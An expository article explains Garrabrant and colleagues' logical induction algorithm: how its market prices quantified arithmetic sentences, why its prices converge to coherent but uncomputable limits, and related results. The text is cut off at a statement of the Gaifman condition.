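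Suppose a trader sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture for 98 cents. The trader could lose 2 cents if the conjecture is true in some remaining world, but is certain to keep the 98 cents if it is false in all of them. Under the stricter rule, the conjecture is false in all of them exactly when PA refutes it. To work out the trader's worst case, the algorithm would therefore have to determine on day one whether PA refutes Goldbach's conjecture, and do the same for every other sentence that anyone traded.

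No algorithm can do this in general, because first-order logic has no decision method. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for one in 1928, a question known as the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, and Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, independently proved that none exists.

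The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* outlines a short argument that uses Q, a weak theory of arithmetic with finitely many axioms. It goes as follows:

1. Join the axioms of Q with "and" to make a single sentence A.
2. Q proves a sentence φ exactly when pure logic proves "A → φ".
3. A program that could decide what pure logic proves could therefore decide what Q proves.
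4. No program can decide what Q proves, so no program can decide what pure logic proves.

The same argument shows that no program can tell, for every pair of sentences, whether the two are consistent in first-order logic. Pure logic proves "A → φ" exactly when A and "¬φ" together lead to a contradiction, so such a program could also decide what Q proves.

Church claimed this result only for provability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The completeness theorem extends it to truth in every structure, but Church objected that the theorem is not constructive. The market depends only on the result for provability, because only a proof of a contradiction excludes a world.

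Turing proved the result using computing machines. For each machine, he wrote a formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point. A general test for provability could therefore be used to determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, and he had already shown that no machine can do this for all machines.

A program can still do half of the test. If it searches through all proofs, it will eventually find the contradiction in any inconsistent set of sentences, but it will search forever without confirming that a consistent set is consistent. The prover in effect spreads this search over the days. Each day the market uses the finite list of results found so far, which a truth table can handle. The worlds that are never ruled out are exactly the ones that the stricter rule would have allowed from the start.

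Because the prover is separate, we can also switch theories, for example from arithmetic to set theory, by replacing the prover without changing the market's algorithm.

### Does the prover do all the logical work?

One could therefore object that the market itself does little logic, because the prover supplies the meaning of the quantifiers and eventually proves every theorem, while the market seems only to copy the results.

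Garrabrant and colleagues remark that it is easy to design a reasoner that ends up giving probability 1 to exactly the provable sentences. The reasoner gives every sentence probability 0 until the prover lists it, then raises its probability to 1. This would be enough if the only aim were to match the prover in the long run.

But the copying market fails the trading test. Let φ_n be the sentence "1+1+…+1 is even", with 2n ones. The sentence alone has more than n characters, so under the standard prover it cannot be on the list by day n, and the copying market prices it at zero. A trader who notices that 2n is even can buy a share of φ_n for nothing on each day n. Each share eventually pays a dollar, and the trader never risks anything.

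To pass the test, a market must anticipate the prover's results. In the 2017 version, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the reasoner's goal as predicting what a rote search for proofs will settle, well before the search settles it. They prove that a logical inductor learns to do this for any series of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long the proofs are. The guarantee applies to series, so it does not require the market to give an individual sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, a high price before a proof arrives.

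## How does the market set a price on a quantified sentence?

Each day, the algorithm works out what all the traders together would buy and sell at any list of prices. It then searches for a list at which they can gain almost nothing. It prices a universal claim the same way it prices "1+1=2".

### Strategies and net worth

Garrabrant and colleagues define a pricing as a computable function that gives every sentence a rational number from 0 to 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings, one per day, and P_n(φ) is the price of φ on day n. (The subscript distinguishes prices from the property P in "P(3)".) In the market their algorithm builds, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any day. If no trader mentions Goldbach's conjecture on a particular day, its price that day is zero simply because nobody is trading it.

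Traders submit their strategies before the day's prices are set, so for each sentence a trader wants to trade, it submits a formula that gives the number of shares to buy as a function of the prices up to and including that day. A negative number means a sale. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a formula an expressible feature. It can be built from past and current prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and the reciprocal of max(1, x), which allows division but not by numbers close to zero.

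For example, let U be "for every x, P(x)", and let u and v be the day's prices of U and P(3). A trader could offer to sell max(0, u − v) shares of U and buy the same number of shares of P(3). If U costs $0.60 and P(3) costs $0.40, the trader sells 0.2 shares of U and buys 0.2 shares of P(3). If U costs no more than P(3), the trader does nothing.

A trading strategy consists of these formulas and a cash term, which records the money spent or received. Selling one share of U for 0.60 and buying one share of P(3) for 0.40 gives

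T = 0.20 − U + P(3).

The total at the day's prices is always zero (here, 0.20 − 0.60 + 0.40 = 0). A trader gains or loses only because shares pay out more or less than they cost.

A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a program can write the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. This limit covers only writing the strategy's formulas, so a trader can respond to prices that take far longer to compute than the strategy itself.

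An early draft by Garrabrant and colleagues, dated August 2016, gives an explicit formula for a trader's net worth. Let T_i(φ) be the number of shares of φ that the trader buys on day i, and let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in the world W and 0 if it is false. Then

worth(W, n) = Σ_{i ≤ n} Σ_φ T_i(φ) · (W(φ) − P_i(φ)).

Each term is a number of shares multiplied by the payout minus the price. The result depends on W, so on any day a trader has many possible net worths, one for each propositionally consistent world that agrees with D_n. The definition of exploitation puts the values for all days into one set:

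{worth(W, n) : n ≥ 1 and W ∈ PC(D_n)}.

A trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to the prover D.

If the prover excludes a world on day 100, a trader's possible gains and losses in that world still count on days 1 to 99. A trader can therefore exploit a market without being sure of a profit. Its losses must be limited and, for any amount, there must be a day on which its net worth exceeds that amount in some world the prover hasn't yet excluded.

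### Selling the universal claim and buying an instance

Suppose that U costs 0.60 and P(3) costs 0.40. Anyone who knows what "every" means can see that this is a mistake. The position T = 0.20 − U + P(3) has four possible values:

| U | P(3) | Value of the position |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.20 |
| false | true | 1.20 |
| false | false | 0.20 |
| true | false | −0.80 |

The position is worth at least 0.20 in every world where "U → P(3)" is true. The implication is false only in the last row, which counts until the prover excludes it.

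Now suppose that the prover publishes "U → P(3)" on day 100, and that the prices never change. A trader who makes this trade every day from day 1 could be down 79.20 dollars on day 99. On day 100, each of the 100 positions is worth at least 0.20 dollars in every remaining world, so the worst case is now a gain of 20 dollars. After 1,000 days, it is a gain of 200 dollars. The trader's net worth is bounded below but not above, so the trader exploits the market. A cautious trader could wait until day 100 and then make the same trade every day without risk.

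A logical inductor therefore cannot keep U 20 cents above P(3) forever, unless the prover never connects the two sentences.

The trader does not need to know whether U is true, or even what P means. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main differences from standard methods of combining expert advice, in which each expert makes its own predictions. A trader can contribute just by correcting one kind of inconsistency in the prices.

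A similar trade works for instances that the prover has not yet connected to U. Under the standard prover, the axiom "U → P(n)" is too long to be listed by day n. Suppose that U costs at least 20 cents more than P(n) on infinitely many days n. A trader can sell U and buy P(n) on one of these days, then wait until the prover lists the axiom for that instance before making another such trade. It never risks more than 80 cents on an open trade, and each trade gains at least 20 cents once its axiom is listed. If the trader traded on all of these days without waiting, it could build up more and more positions whose axioms were still missing, and its possible losses might have no limit.

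This trader would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor the gap can be 20 cents or more on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any fixed gap, such as one cent. From some day on, the market therefore prices U at most slightly above P(n) on day n, before the prover publishes the axiom connecting them. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same technique, with at most one share outstanding at a time, to prove their result about series of theorems.

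### Why must traders respond continuously?

The prices depend on the traders' orders, and the orders depend on the prices, so there may be no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a sentence χ that means "my price today is below 50 cents". If χ costs less than 50 cents, it is true and pays a dollar; otherwise it is false and pays nothing. Suppose a trader buys a share of χ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. This trader places an order at every price, so no price is stable.

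*Logical Induction* therefore requires the formulas to be continuous, so that a small enough change in prices changes the order only slightly. If a trader with a continuous formula buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between. For instance, a trader that orders 10 × (0.50 − p) shares of χ at price p orders none at 50 cents. All the operations allowed in an expressible feature are continuous, so a trader cannot write a formula with a sudden switch. In effect, traders can read the prices only to a finite precision.

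Suppose only two traders place orders for U, and their orders vary continuously with its price p. The first demands 0.9 − p shares and the second demands 2(0.3 − p). Their total demand is 1.5 − 3p, which is zero at p = 0.5, so the market sets that price. The first trader then buys 0.4 of a share and the second sells 0.4. The price is a weighted average of 90 cents and 30 cents, and the trader who values U at 30 cents counts double because its orders change twice as fast with the price.

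Traders can also link the prices of different sentences. Suppose that one trader demands 0.60 − u shares of U and another demands 0.40 − v shares of P(3). On their own, they would produce prices of 60 and 40 cents. Now add a trader who sells k(u − v) shares of U and buys the same number of shares of P(3) whenever u is greater than v. Total demand for each sentence is zero when

0.60 − u − k(u − v) = 0,

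0.40 − v + k(u − v) = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives u − v = 0.20/(1 + 2k). The gap is about 7 cents if k is 1 and about 1 cent if k is 10. The more this trader trades, the closer the prices come to being consistent with "U → P(3)". In the early draft, Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the market learns because foolish traders soon lose their money, while successful ones grow rich and can trade more, which gives their orders more influence on prices.

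### The algorithm

A real logical inductor has to keep infinitely many traders from exploiting its prices. The algorithm in the 2016 paper has three parts, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. TradingFirm merges the traders into a single strategy each day, using Budgeter to limit their losses. MarketMaker then sets prices at which this combined strategy gains almost nothing.

MarketMaker starts from the day's combined strategy and all past prices. The strategy mentions only finitely many sentences, and MarketMaker needs a price for each. To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting them:

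new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price of φ + number of shares of φ demanded)).

"Logical Induction" concedes that adding a price to a number of shares is odd, but the rule raises the price of anything the strategy would buy, lowers the price of anything it would sell, and keeps every price between 0 and 1. A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the rule is a continuous map from that cube to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

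If the rule leaves all the prices unchanged, then for each sentence the strategy either does not trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0. A share never pays more than $1 or less than $0, so the strategy makes no profit in any world.

The theorem guarantees that such prices exist, but repeating the rule may not lead to them. For the two traders with a total demand of 1.5 − 3p, the rule turns p into 1.5 − 2p, cut off at 0 and 1. The rule leaves 0.5 unchanged, but if we start at 0.6, we get 0.3, 0.9, 0, 1, and then the price alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

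MarketMaker instead searches by brute force through all lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the strategy can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Continuity ensures that there is such a list close to the fixed point. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the combined strategy can never gain more than a dollar in total.

In this test, "any world" includes every assignment of true and false to the traded sentences, even one that makes both φ and "not φ" true. MarketMaker does not use the prover's list or even the meanings of "and" and "not", so it treats sentences purely as labels.

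Budgeter uses the prover's list to do the scaling-down described earlier. Given a budget of b dollars, it first checks whether the trader's past trades could already have lost b dollars or more in some world that the list had not ruled out at the time. If so, it cancels all further trades. Otherwise it shrinks the day's trade just enough to keep the trader within the budget.

Suppose a trader with a budget of 1 dollar and no earlier trades wants to sell 5 shares of U at 0.60 and buy 5 shares of P(3) at 0.40. If the axiom "U → P(3)" is not yet on the prover's list, the trader could lose 4 dollars, so Budgeter cuts the trade to a quarter of its size, or 1.25 shares of each sentence. If the axiom is on the list, the trade gains at least 1 dollar in every remaining world, so Budgeter allows all 5 shares, and the trader has four times as much influence on the two prices. Traders can also run the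 prover's program themselves, as far as their time limit allows, and base their strategies on the results. These are the only two ways the algorithm uses the prover's theorems.

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No program can determine in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each program for the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, its trade for the day is zero. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list.

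Trader number k joins the firm on day k. The amount of money a trader will need to risk is unknown, so the firm includes a version of the trader with a budget of 1 dollar, another with 2 dollars, and so on. It multiplies the trades of trader k's version with budget b by 2^(−k−b). There are infinitely many versions, but on any day every sufficiently large budget leaves the trader's orders unchanged, so the sum of the scaled trades can be computed in finitely many steps. Since the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2, the versions together can never lose more than 2 dollars.

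The proof that this works is now short:

1. Suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits the market. One of its versions in the firm has a large enough budget to make all the same trades from the day it joins, so that version exploits the market too.
2. The firm holds a fixed fraction of that version's position and loses at most 2 dollars on everything else. The firm's possible net worth therefore has no upper bound.
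3. But MarketMaker chose prices at which the firm never gains more than 1 dollar, so no such trader exists.

This still allows individual traders to win a lot of money. The version of trader 10 with a $5 budget has a weight of 2⁻¹⁵, or 1/32,768, so the proof limits its gains to 3 × 32,768 = 98,304 dollars. A market can therefore misprice a universal claim for a very long time and still satisfy the criterion.

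### Does any part of the algorithm look inside a quantifier?

No part of the algorithm does. Budgeter looks further into a sentence than the other two, but only as far as truth tables require.

The quantifiers matter only in the theorems that the prover prints and the sentences that the traders choose. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "invent" their "theories" by brute force. The list of traders contains every fast enough program, including a very simple one that writes "∀x P(x)" and "P(n)" for each n, and offers to sell the first and buy the second. It also contains the program that does the opposite, which loses money once the axioms arrive.

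In the early draft, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the prover as a shrinking set of worlds, so the algorithm does not need a list of theorems. In their example, a world remains in the set on day n if no proof of at most n characters derives a contradiction from PA and the truth values in that world. First-order proofs then exclude worlds directly, and the algorithm only needs a way to check whether a given assignment to finitely many sentences is still possible.

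*A Measure Theoretic Generalization of Logical Induction* replaces the prover with a shrinking sequence of closed sets in a space of possibilities and ignores computation. The points of this space can be propositionally consistent worlds, or they can be infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1, which contain no quantifiers. Trading strategies must still be continuous.

### How long does it take?

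Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. They give no formula for the running time because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational prices.

MarketMaker's search alone is impractical for all but the smallest cases. With only ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰ possible price lists, and MarketMaker has to check each one against up to 1,024 combinations of true and false. The full algorithm cannot run in polynomial time either, because for any polynomial, it eventually has to simulate a trader whose running time exceeds that polynomial.

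Faster markets are possible if we restrict the traders. In the 2017 version, Garrabrant and colleagues note that the polynomial time limit is not essential to the definition. The same construction works with, for example, traders that run in linear time, but the resulting market would learn fewer patterns. The 2016 paper suggests testing whether a market with very fast traders and approximate methods for finding prices could learn logical patterns in some limited domain.

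A faster computer would not remove another limitation, which concerns how many days the market needs. Suppose that a program could take any theorem φ and any margin ε, and calculate a day after which the price of φ always stays above 1 − ε. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no such program exists for a theory like PA, because we could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable:

- We search for a proof of φ. At the same time, we look for a day on which the price of φ is lower than the program promised for theorems.
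- If φ is a theorem, we eventually find a proof, and the price never breaks the promise.
- If φ is not a theorem, its price settles at some value below 1. It therefore breaks the promise for a small enough margin, and we can conclude that φ has no proof.

No algorithm can decide provability in PA, so the supposed program cannot exist. Therefore, even if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, no general method can calculate how long we would have to wait for its price to stay above 99 cents.

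Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm also has no obvious way to direct its effort towards a particular sentence, such as the conjecture, or towards other sentences that might prove or refute it.

### One prover or every prover?

A market can satisfy the criterion for one prover but not for another. The algorithm, however, produces a logical inductor for any prover we attach to it. In online discussion of the paper, one researcher has argued that the definition should require this generality. Otherwise, someone who knew in advance what a particular prover would publish could design a market around it, and the market would not have to learn anything.

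Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on any finite number of days. So if a programmer knows that the prover will publish a certain theorem on day one million, they can set the theorem's price to a dollar on every day before then.

But a market can fail the existing criterion by pricing sentences correctly too early. Suppose a market prices every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0 from the first day. No program could compute these prices for PA, but a trader could still exploit them. Let ψ_n be the sentence "1+1+…+1 is odd", with 2n ones. It is false, so its price is 0. Under the standard prover, ψ_n is too long to appear in any theorem listed by day n, so on that day it is still true in some of the remaining worlds. A trader who buys n shares of ψ_n on each day n pays nothing, and on that day its holdings are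 worth at least n dollars in some remaining world. The trader's possible net worth has no upper bound and never falls below zero, so the trader exploits the market even though all its shares turn out to be worthless.

The same researcher described a weaker criterion that some unchanging markets can pass. For a single prover, it would admit markets that rely on foreknowledge. But he reported an unpublished result, which he credited mostly to Sam Eisenstat, that a method satisfying the weaker criterion for every prover also satisfies the original one. He was recalling the theorem from memory and said it might need further technical assumptions. If it holds, whether a method works for every prover matters much more than which of the two criteria we choose.

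A method that works for every prover cannot have the meaning of "for every" built into its prices. It has to learn that U implies P(3) from a prover that publishes "U → P(3)", and it would have to learn that U implies ¬P(3) if the prover published "U → ¬P(3)" instead.

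## What probability does a quantified sentence end up with?

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence φ converges to a single value, which Garrabrant and colleagues write as P_∞(φ). This limit is 1 if the theory proves φ, 0 if the theory refutes φ, and strictly between 0 and 1 if the theory does neither, as is the case for some universal claims.

### Why prices settle

In a logical inductor, the price of U, the claim "for every x, P(x)", converges. Suppose instead that it fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time without knowing anything about U. Its gains would have no limit, which a logical inductor does not allow. The same argument rules out endless swings between any other pair of prices, so the price must converge.

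The real proof needs a more careful trader. Traders must respond continuously to prices, so this one starts buying at 45 cents and reaches a full share only at 40. It sells gradually between 55 and 60 cents, and each full round still gains at least 10 cents. To limit its risk, it never holds more than one share. A trader with no such cap might buy 10 shares before its first sale, 100 before its second and 1,000 before its third. Every batch would make money, but the possible losses along the way would grow without limit.

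This argument doesn't require any share to pay out, so it doesn't depend on the prover. The price of a sentence converges even if the sentence is never proved or disproved.

### The limits are coherent

The limits obey the three rules of coherence, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with one kind of trader for each rule.

- **Theorems.** Suppose that PA proves φ but the price of φ settles at 90 cents. From some day on, φ is true in every remaining world and costs less than 95 cents. A trader who then buys one share a day gains at least 5 cents a day without risk.
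- **Refutable sentences.** If PA refutes φ and its price settles above zero, a trader can sell a share every day in the same way.
- **Incompatible sentences.** Suppose that PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, and that the prices settle at 30 cents for φ, 40 for ψ and 60 for "φ or ψ". Once the prover has ruled out the worlds where both are true, a share of "φ or ψ" pays exactly as much as a share of φ and a share of ψ together. A trader can buy the first for about 60 cents and sell the other two for about 70, and so gain about 10 cents a day whichever sentence is true.

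These traders have to start on the right day, and no general method can calculate which day that is. The proof still works because, for every possible day, some trader has that day written into its program, and no trader whose program is fast enough can exploit a logical inductor.

Coherence in the limit removes the oddities of treating quantified sentences as units. Two copies of Goldbach's conjecture that differ only in the name of a variable can have different probabilities on any given day, but their limiting probabilities are equal because PA proves them equivalent. Similarly, PA proves "U → P(3)", so P_∞(U) ≤ P_∞(P(3)).

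Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that numbers obeying the three rules define a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory. If the theory includes the quantifier axioms, these worlds are its first-order completions, so P_∞(U) is the total probability of the completions that contain U. Without those axioms, the limits still exist, but the distribution can also give probability to worlds in which U is true and P(3) is false.

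### What the limit reveals about truth

The table below assumes that PA proves no false sentences about the ordinary numbers.

| What PA does with the sentence | Limit probability | A Π1 sentence is then | A Σ1 sentence is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| proves it | 1 | true | true |
| refutes it | 0 | false | false |
| neither | strictly between 0 and 1 | true | false |

The last row holds because PA proves every true Σ1 sentence and refutes every false Π1 sentence.

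So a Π1 sentence is true exactly when its limit probability in a market over PA is above zero. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, its price goes to 0. If it is true, its price converges to a positive value, which is 1 only if PA proves the conjecture. The same holds for the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to a Π1 sentence.

"This program eventually halts" is a Σ1 sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the program runs forever but PA cannot prove that it does, the probability that it halts does not converge to 0.

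For more complex sentences, such as "this program halts on every input", a limit strictly between 0 and 1 shows only that PA neither proves nor disproves the sentence, not whether it is true.

### Why independent sentences stay between 0 and 1

Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. To prove it, they suppose that PA does not refute φ but the price of φ still goes to 0. A trader starts with one dollar and buys one share when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The total cost never exceeds a dollar. By the time the price has fallen below 1/1,024, the trader can own 10 shares.

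Since PA does not refute φ, on every day there is still a world in which φ is true that has not been ruled out. In that world the 10 shares are worth 10 dollars, so the trader is more than 9 dollars ahead. If the price keeps falling toward 0, the trader's possible net worth grows without limit, while the trader never risks more than its first dollar. A logical inductor's prices cannot be exploited this way, so the price of φ stays away from 0 in the long run. If PA does not prove φ, a trader who sells shares instead of buying them keeps the price away from 1.

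This trader may never receive any money, since the prover never confirms an independent sentence. Its gains count only because exploitation is defined by what a trader's holdings are worth in every world that the prover has not ruled out.

Non-dogmatism applies only to the limit. A market can price φ at 0 on day 23 and still be a logical inductor, provided the price later recovers. In ordinary Bayesian updating, by contrast, a probability of 0 can never rise, because Bayes' theorem only multiplies it by another number.

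### How close to 0 or 1 can the limit be?

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how long a description the sentence needs. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print φ. (They use a version of this measure in which no valid program is the beginning of another.) For each logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that

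P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not refute φ, and

P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not prove φ.

*Logical Induction* calls these Occam bounds, because the guaranteed distance from 0 and 1 is larger for simpler sentences. If C were 0.1, for example, an independent sentence with a 20-bit description would end up with a probability between about 0.0000001 and 0.9999999. With a 30-bit description, the guaranteed distance would be about a thousand times smaller.

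The proof uses a trader who buys many sentences at once. One version buys up to 10 shares of any sentence whose price is below 2^(−κ)/10, so it spends at most 2^(−κ) dollars on each sentence. Its total spending is at most one dollar, because no valid program is the beginning of another. If the limit price of some unrefuted sentence is below 2^(−κ)/20, this trader ends up with 10 shares of it and is at least 9 dollars ahead in some remaining world. If no constant C worked, there would be similar traders with 100 shares, 1,000 shares and so on, and a suitable mixture of them would exploit the market.

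No program can compute κ exactly, but the trader can keep searching for shorter programs, so its estimates of 2^(−κ) rise towards the true value.

The bounds are far too weak to use as estimates. The theorem gives no value for C, and κ measures only the length of the sentence's shortest description, which has little to do with how plausible the sentence is. A sentence and its negation have nearly the same κ, so the bounds keep both limits away from 0 but don't show which is larger.

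### Infinitely many axioms at once

Non-dogmatism applies to one sentence at a time, but a theory such as ZFC has infinitely many axioms. Suppose a market starts with only the axioms of first-order logic and a symbol ∈ with no fixed meaning. If it gave each axiom of ZFC a probability of 1/2 and treated the axioms as independent, the first ten together would have a probability of about one in a thousand, and all of them together would have a probability of zero.

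The Occam bounds do not prevent this. A program that prints the conjunction of the first n axioms has to encode n, so its length tends to grow with n, and the lower bound on the conjunction's probability shrinks towards zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a separate theorem, uniform non-dogmatism, for this case. If a program can print a list of sentences that are jointly consistent with the theory, then there is a single number ε > 0 such that every sentence on the list has a limit probability of at least ε. For example, if the nth sentence is the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC, and ZFC is consistent, the limit gives positive probability to all the axioms of ZFC being true together.

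The trader in this proof buys up to 100 shares of sentences on the list, each for less than a cent, so it spends at most a dollar. On every day, some world remains in which the whole list is true, and 100 shares are worth 100 dollars in that world. If the limit prices on the list came arbitrarily close to zero, the possible gains of traders like this one could be arbitrarily large.

### The price of "PA is consistent"

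PA neither proves nor refutes the sentence "PA is consistent", so the probability that a logical inductor over PA assigns to it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

People who are sure that PA is consistent may find this strange. For any computable length, the market does learn to give a high price to the claim that PA has no proof of 0=1 within that length. But the prover never publishes anything that excludes nonstandard numbers, so its output never rules out the completions of PA that contain "PA is inconsistent". Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to a philosopher who, when asked about consistency in general, starts talking about nonstandard numbers.

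The limit need not be especially high. No theorem determines whether it is closer to 0.9 or 0.1, and it may differ from one logical inductor to another. A number between two such limits need not itself be the limit of any logical inductor. According to a comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, there are only countably many logical inductors, because each one is a program. They therefore have only countably many limits, while two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages.

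A market can fail the trading test by being certain of a true sentence that its prover cannot establish. For example, a market that priced every Π1 sentence at 1 until someone found a counterexample would have correct limits for all Π1 sentences. But it would price "PA is consistent" at 1, so a trader could collect free shares in "PA is inconsistent". That sentence is true in some worlds that a prover for PA never excludes, so the market would fail the test relative to that prover.

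This is a drawback of defining the test by what the prover has not ruled out, but the definition also keeps the market usable if someone later adopts a new axiom.

### Adding consistency as an assumption

Let A be "PA is consistent". Someone who accepts A can ask for prices conditional on it, using the usual ratio:

P_n(φ | A) = P_n(φ and A) / P_n(A).

Early prices can push this ratio above 1. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the market's prices do not yet follow the rules for "and", so a conjunction is priced at 12 cents and one of its parts at 1 cent, which gives a conditional probability of 1,200%. They therefore cap the ratio at 1, and they also set it to 1 when the price of the condition is zero.

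"Logical Induction" proves that the conditional prices form a logical inductor over the stronger theory, PA plus A, so all the results about limits apply to that theory. The conditional probabilities of A and of every sentence that PA can derive from A go to 1. Yuan explains that conditioning a coherent probability on A removes the models of PA in which PA is inconsistent.

Some uncertainty about consistency remains even given A, the sentence "PA is consistent". Let B be "PA plus A is consistent". By Gödel's theorem, PA plus A cannot prove B. B implies A, because adding an axiom to an inconsistent theory cannot make it consistent. If the limit prices of A and B are 0.80 and 0.60, the limit price of B given A is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

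The proof of the theorem turns a bet at the conditional price into an ordinary trade. To bet on B given A at these prices, a trader buys one share of "B and A" for 60 cents and sells 0.75 of a share of A, which brings in 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 dollars. The trade costs nothing overall, and its value depends on the world:

| A | B | Value of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| true | false | −0.75 |
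| false | false | 0 |

If A is true, this has the same result as buying B for 75 cents. If A is false, the trader neither gains nor loses money. So if one trader could exploit the conditional prices, another could exploit the original prices by making the same bets in this form. The construction divides by the price of A, which is safe only because non-dogmatism keeps that price from approaching zero in the long run.

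The theorem also covers infinite lists of axioms. On day n, we condition the market on the first n axioms, and uniform non-dogmatism keeps the probability of their conjunction above a fixed positive number. We can therefore obtain a logical inductor over PA by conditioning a market over an empty theory on PA's axioms. The post *what are universal inductors again* describes a more general version, in which a single logical inductor over bit strings can serve as one for PA, ZFC or another theory if we let the bits stand for sentences and condition on those that stand for proved theorems.

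Conditioning works just as well on the false sentence "PA is inconsistent", which is also consistent with PA. Choosing between the two assumptions requires a reason from outside PA.

### Why nobody can compute the limit

A program can calculate each day's prices, and P_n(φ) approaches P_∞(φ) as the program runs, but it is difficult to know when P_n(φ) is close enough to stop. Logicians call a quantity like P_∞(φ) limit-computable, or Δ2.

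If the price of φ will ever again be more than a cent away from today's price, we will eventually find out by running the market, but if it won't, we could wait forever without learning that. Someone with an oracle for such questions could ask each day until the answer was no, and that day's price would be within a cent of the limit.

A cleverer method would not remove the need for an oracle. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no coherent probability over PA is computable. They don't discuss logical induction, but the result applies to P_∞ because it is coherent. Their argument shows that a program for the probabilities would give us a program for a completion of PA:

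1. List all the sentences of arithmetic. The probabilities of the first sentence and its negation add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. Compute both more and more precisely until one is definitely above zero, and keep that sentence.
2. Do the same with the next sentence, this time using the probability that it or its negation is true together with everything kept so far. Again, at least one option has positive probability.
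3. Continue through the whole list. The sentences kept at any stage have positive probability together, so they are consistent with PA. By compactness, the whole infinite collection is also consistent with PA.
4. The collection settles every sentence, so it is a completion of PA, and a program has produced it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do this.

A program that gives steadily improving lower bounds on a coherent probability, such as "the probability of φ is at least 0.3", would be as good as one that computes it. A lower bound of 0.6 on the probability of "not φ" is an upper bound of 0.4 on the probability of φ, so lower bounds on both sentences would close in on the exact value. Mercier and colleagues accordingly prove that no coherent probability over PA belongs to the classes Σ1 or Π1, whose members a program can approach steadily from below or from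 above.

The next level up, Δ2, is achievable. Mercier and colleagues show this with a construction that goes back to Solomon Feferman. It runs through all the sentences and adds each one to PA unless the theory built so far refutes it, in which case it adds the negation. This produces a completion of PA, and assigning probability 1 to the sentences in it and 0 to the rest is coherent and limit-computable. A weighted average of the assignments from several such completions also gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

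A logical inductor's limit, P_∞, is at the same level but is less dogmatic. Take eleven independent sentences, no two of which can be true together. An average of ten completions gives at least one of them probability 0, because each completion contains at most one, whereas P_∞ gives all eleven a positive probability. P_∞ does not satisfy the Gaifman condition, however. Mercier and colleagues prove that this condition would force a coherent probability over PA to match truth in the standard model.

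### Incoherent every day, coherent in the limit

No coherent probability over PA is computable. A logical inductor's prices on any given day are computable, so by this theorem they are incoherent. The prices become coherent only in the limit, which is therefore not computable.

For example, the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences each day, so infinitely many theorems of PA have a price of zero that day. Each theorem's price eventually stays above 99 cents, but there is no single day after which this is true of all theorems.

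Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities too weak to be useful, because the value calculated at any finite stage may be far from the limit, and nothing shows whether it is too high or too low. This objection does apply to P_∞. If Goldbach's conjecture has a probability of 0.97 today, its limit need not be anywhere near 0.97.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that Abram Demski had already published a computable method with a coherent limit in 2012. They think the main advantage of their own method is that its prices become reasonable early, before the proofs are found.

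Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for computable probabilities over "impossible worlds", which need not be logically consistent. They would require only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" can conclude B. The propositionally consistent worlds of logical induction fit this description because this rule holds in all of them from the first day. The prover gradually removes those that violate the logical rules for "for every".

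## Does certainty about every instance bring certainty about the universal claim?

In a logical inductor, it does not. If PA proves every instance of a universal claim but not the claim itself, the limit probability of each instance is 1 and the limit probability of the claim is lower. Logical inductors therefore violate the Gaifman condition, which Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. Write U for "for every x, P(x)" and C_n for the conjunction of its first n instances. The condition is

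Pr(U) = lim Pr(C_n) as n → ∞.

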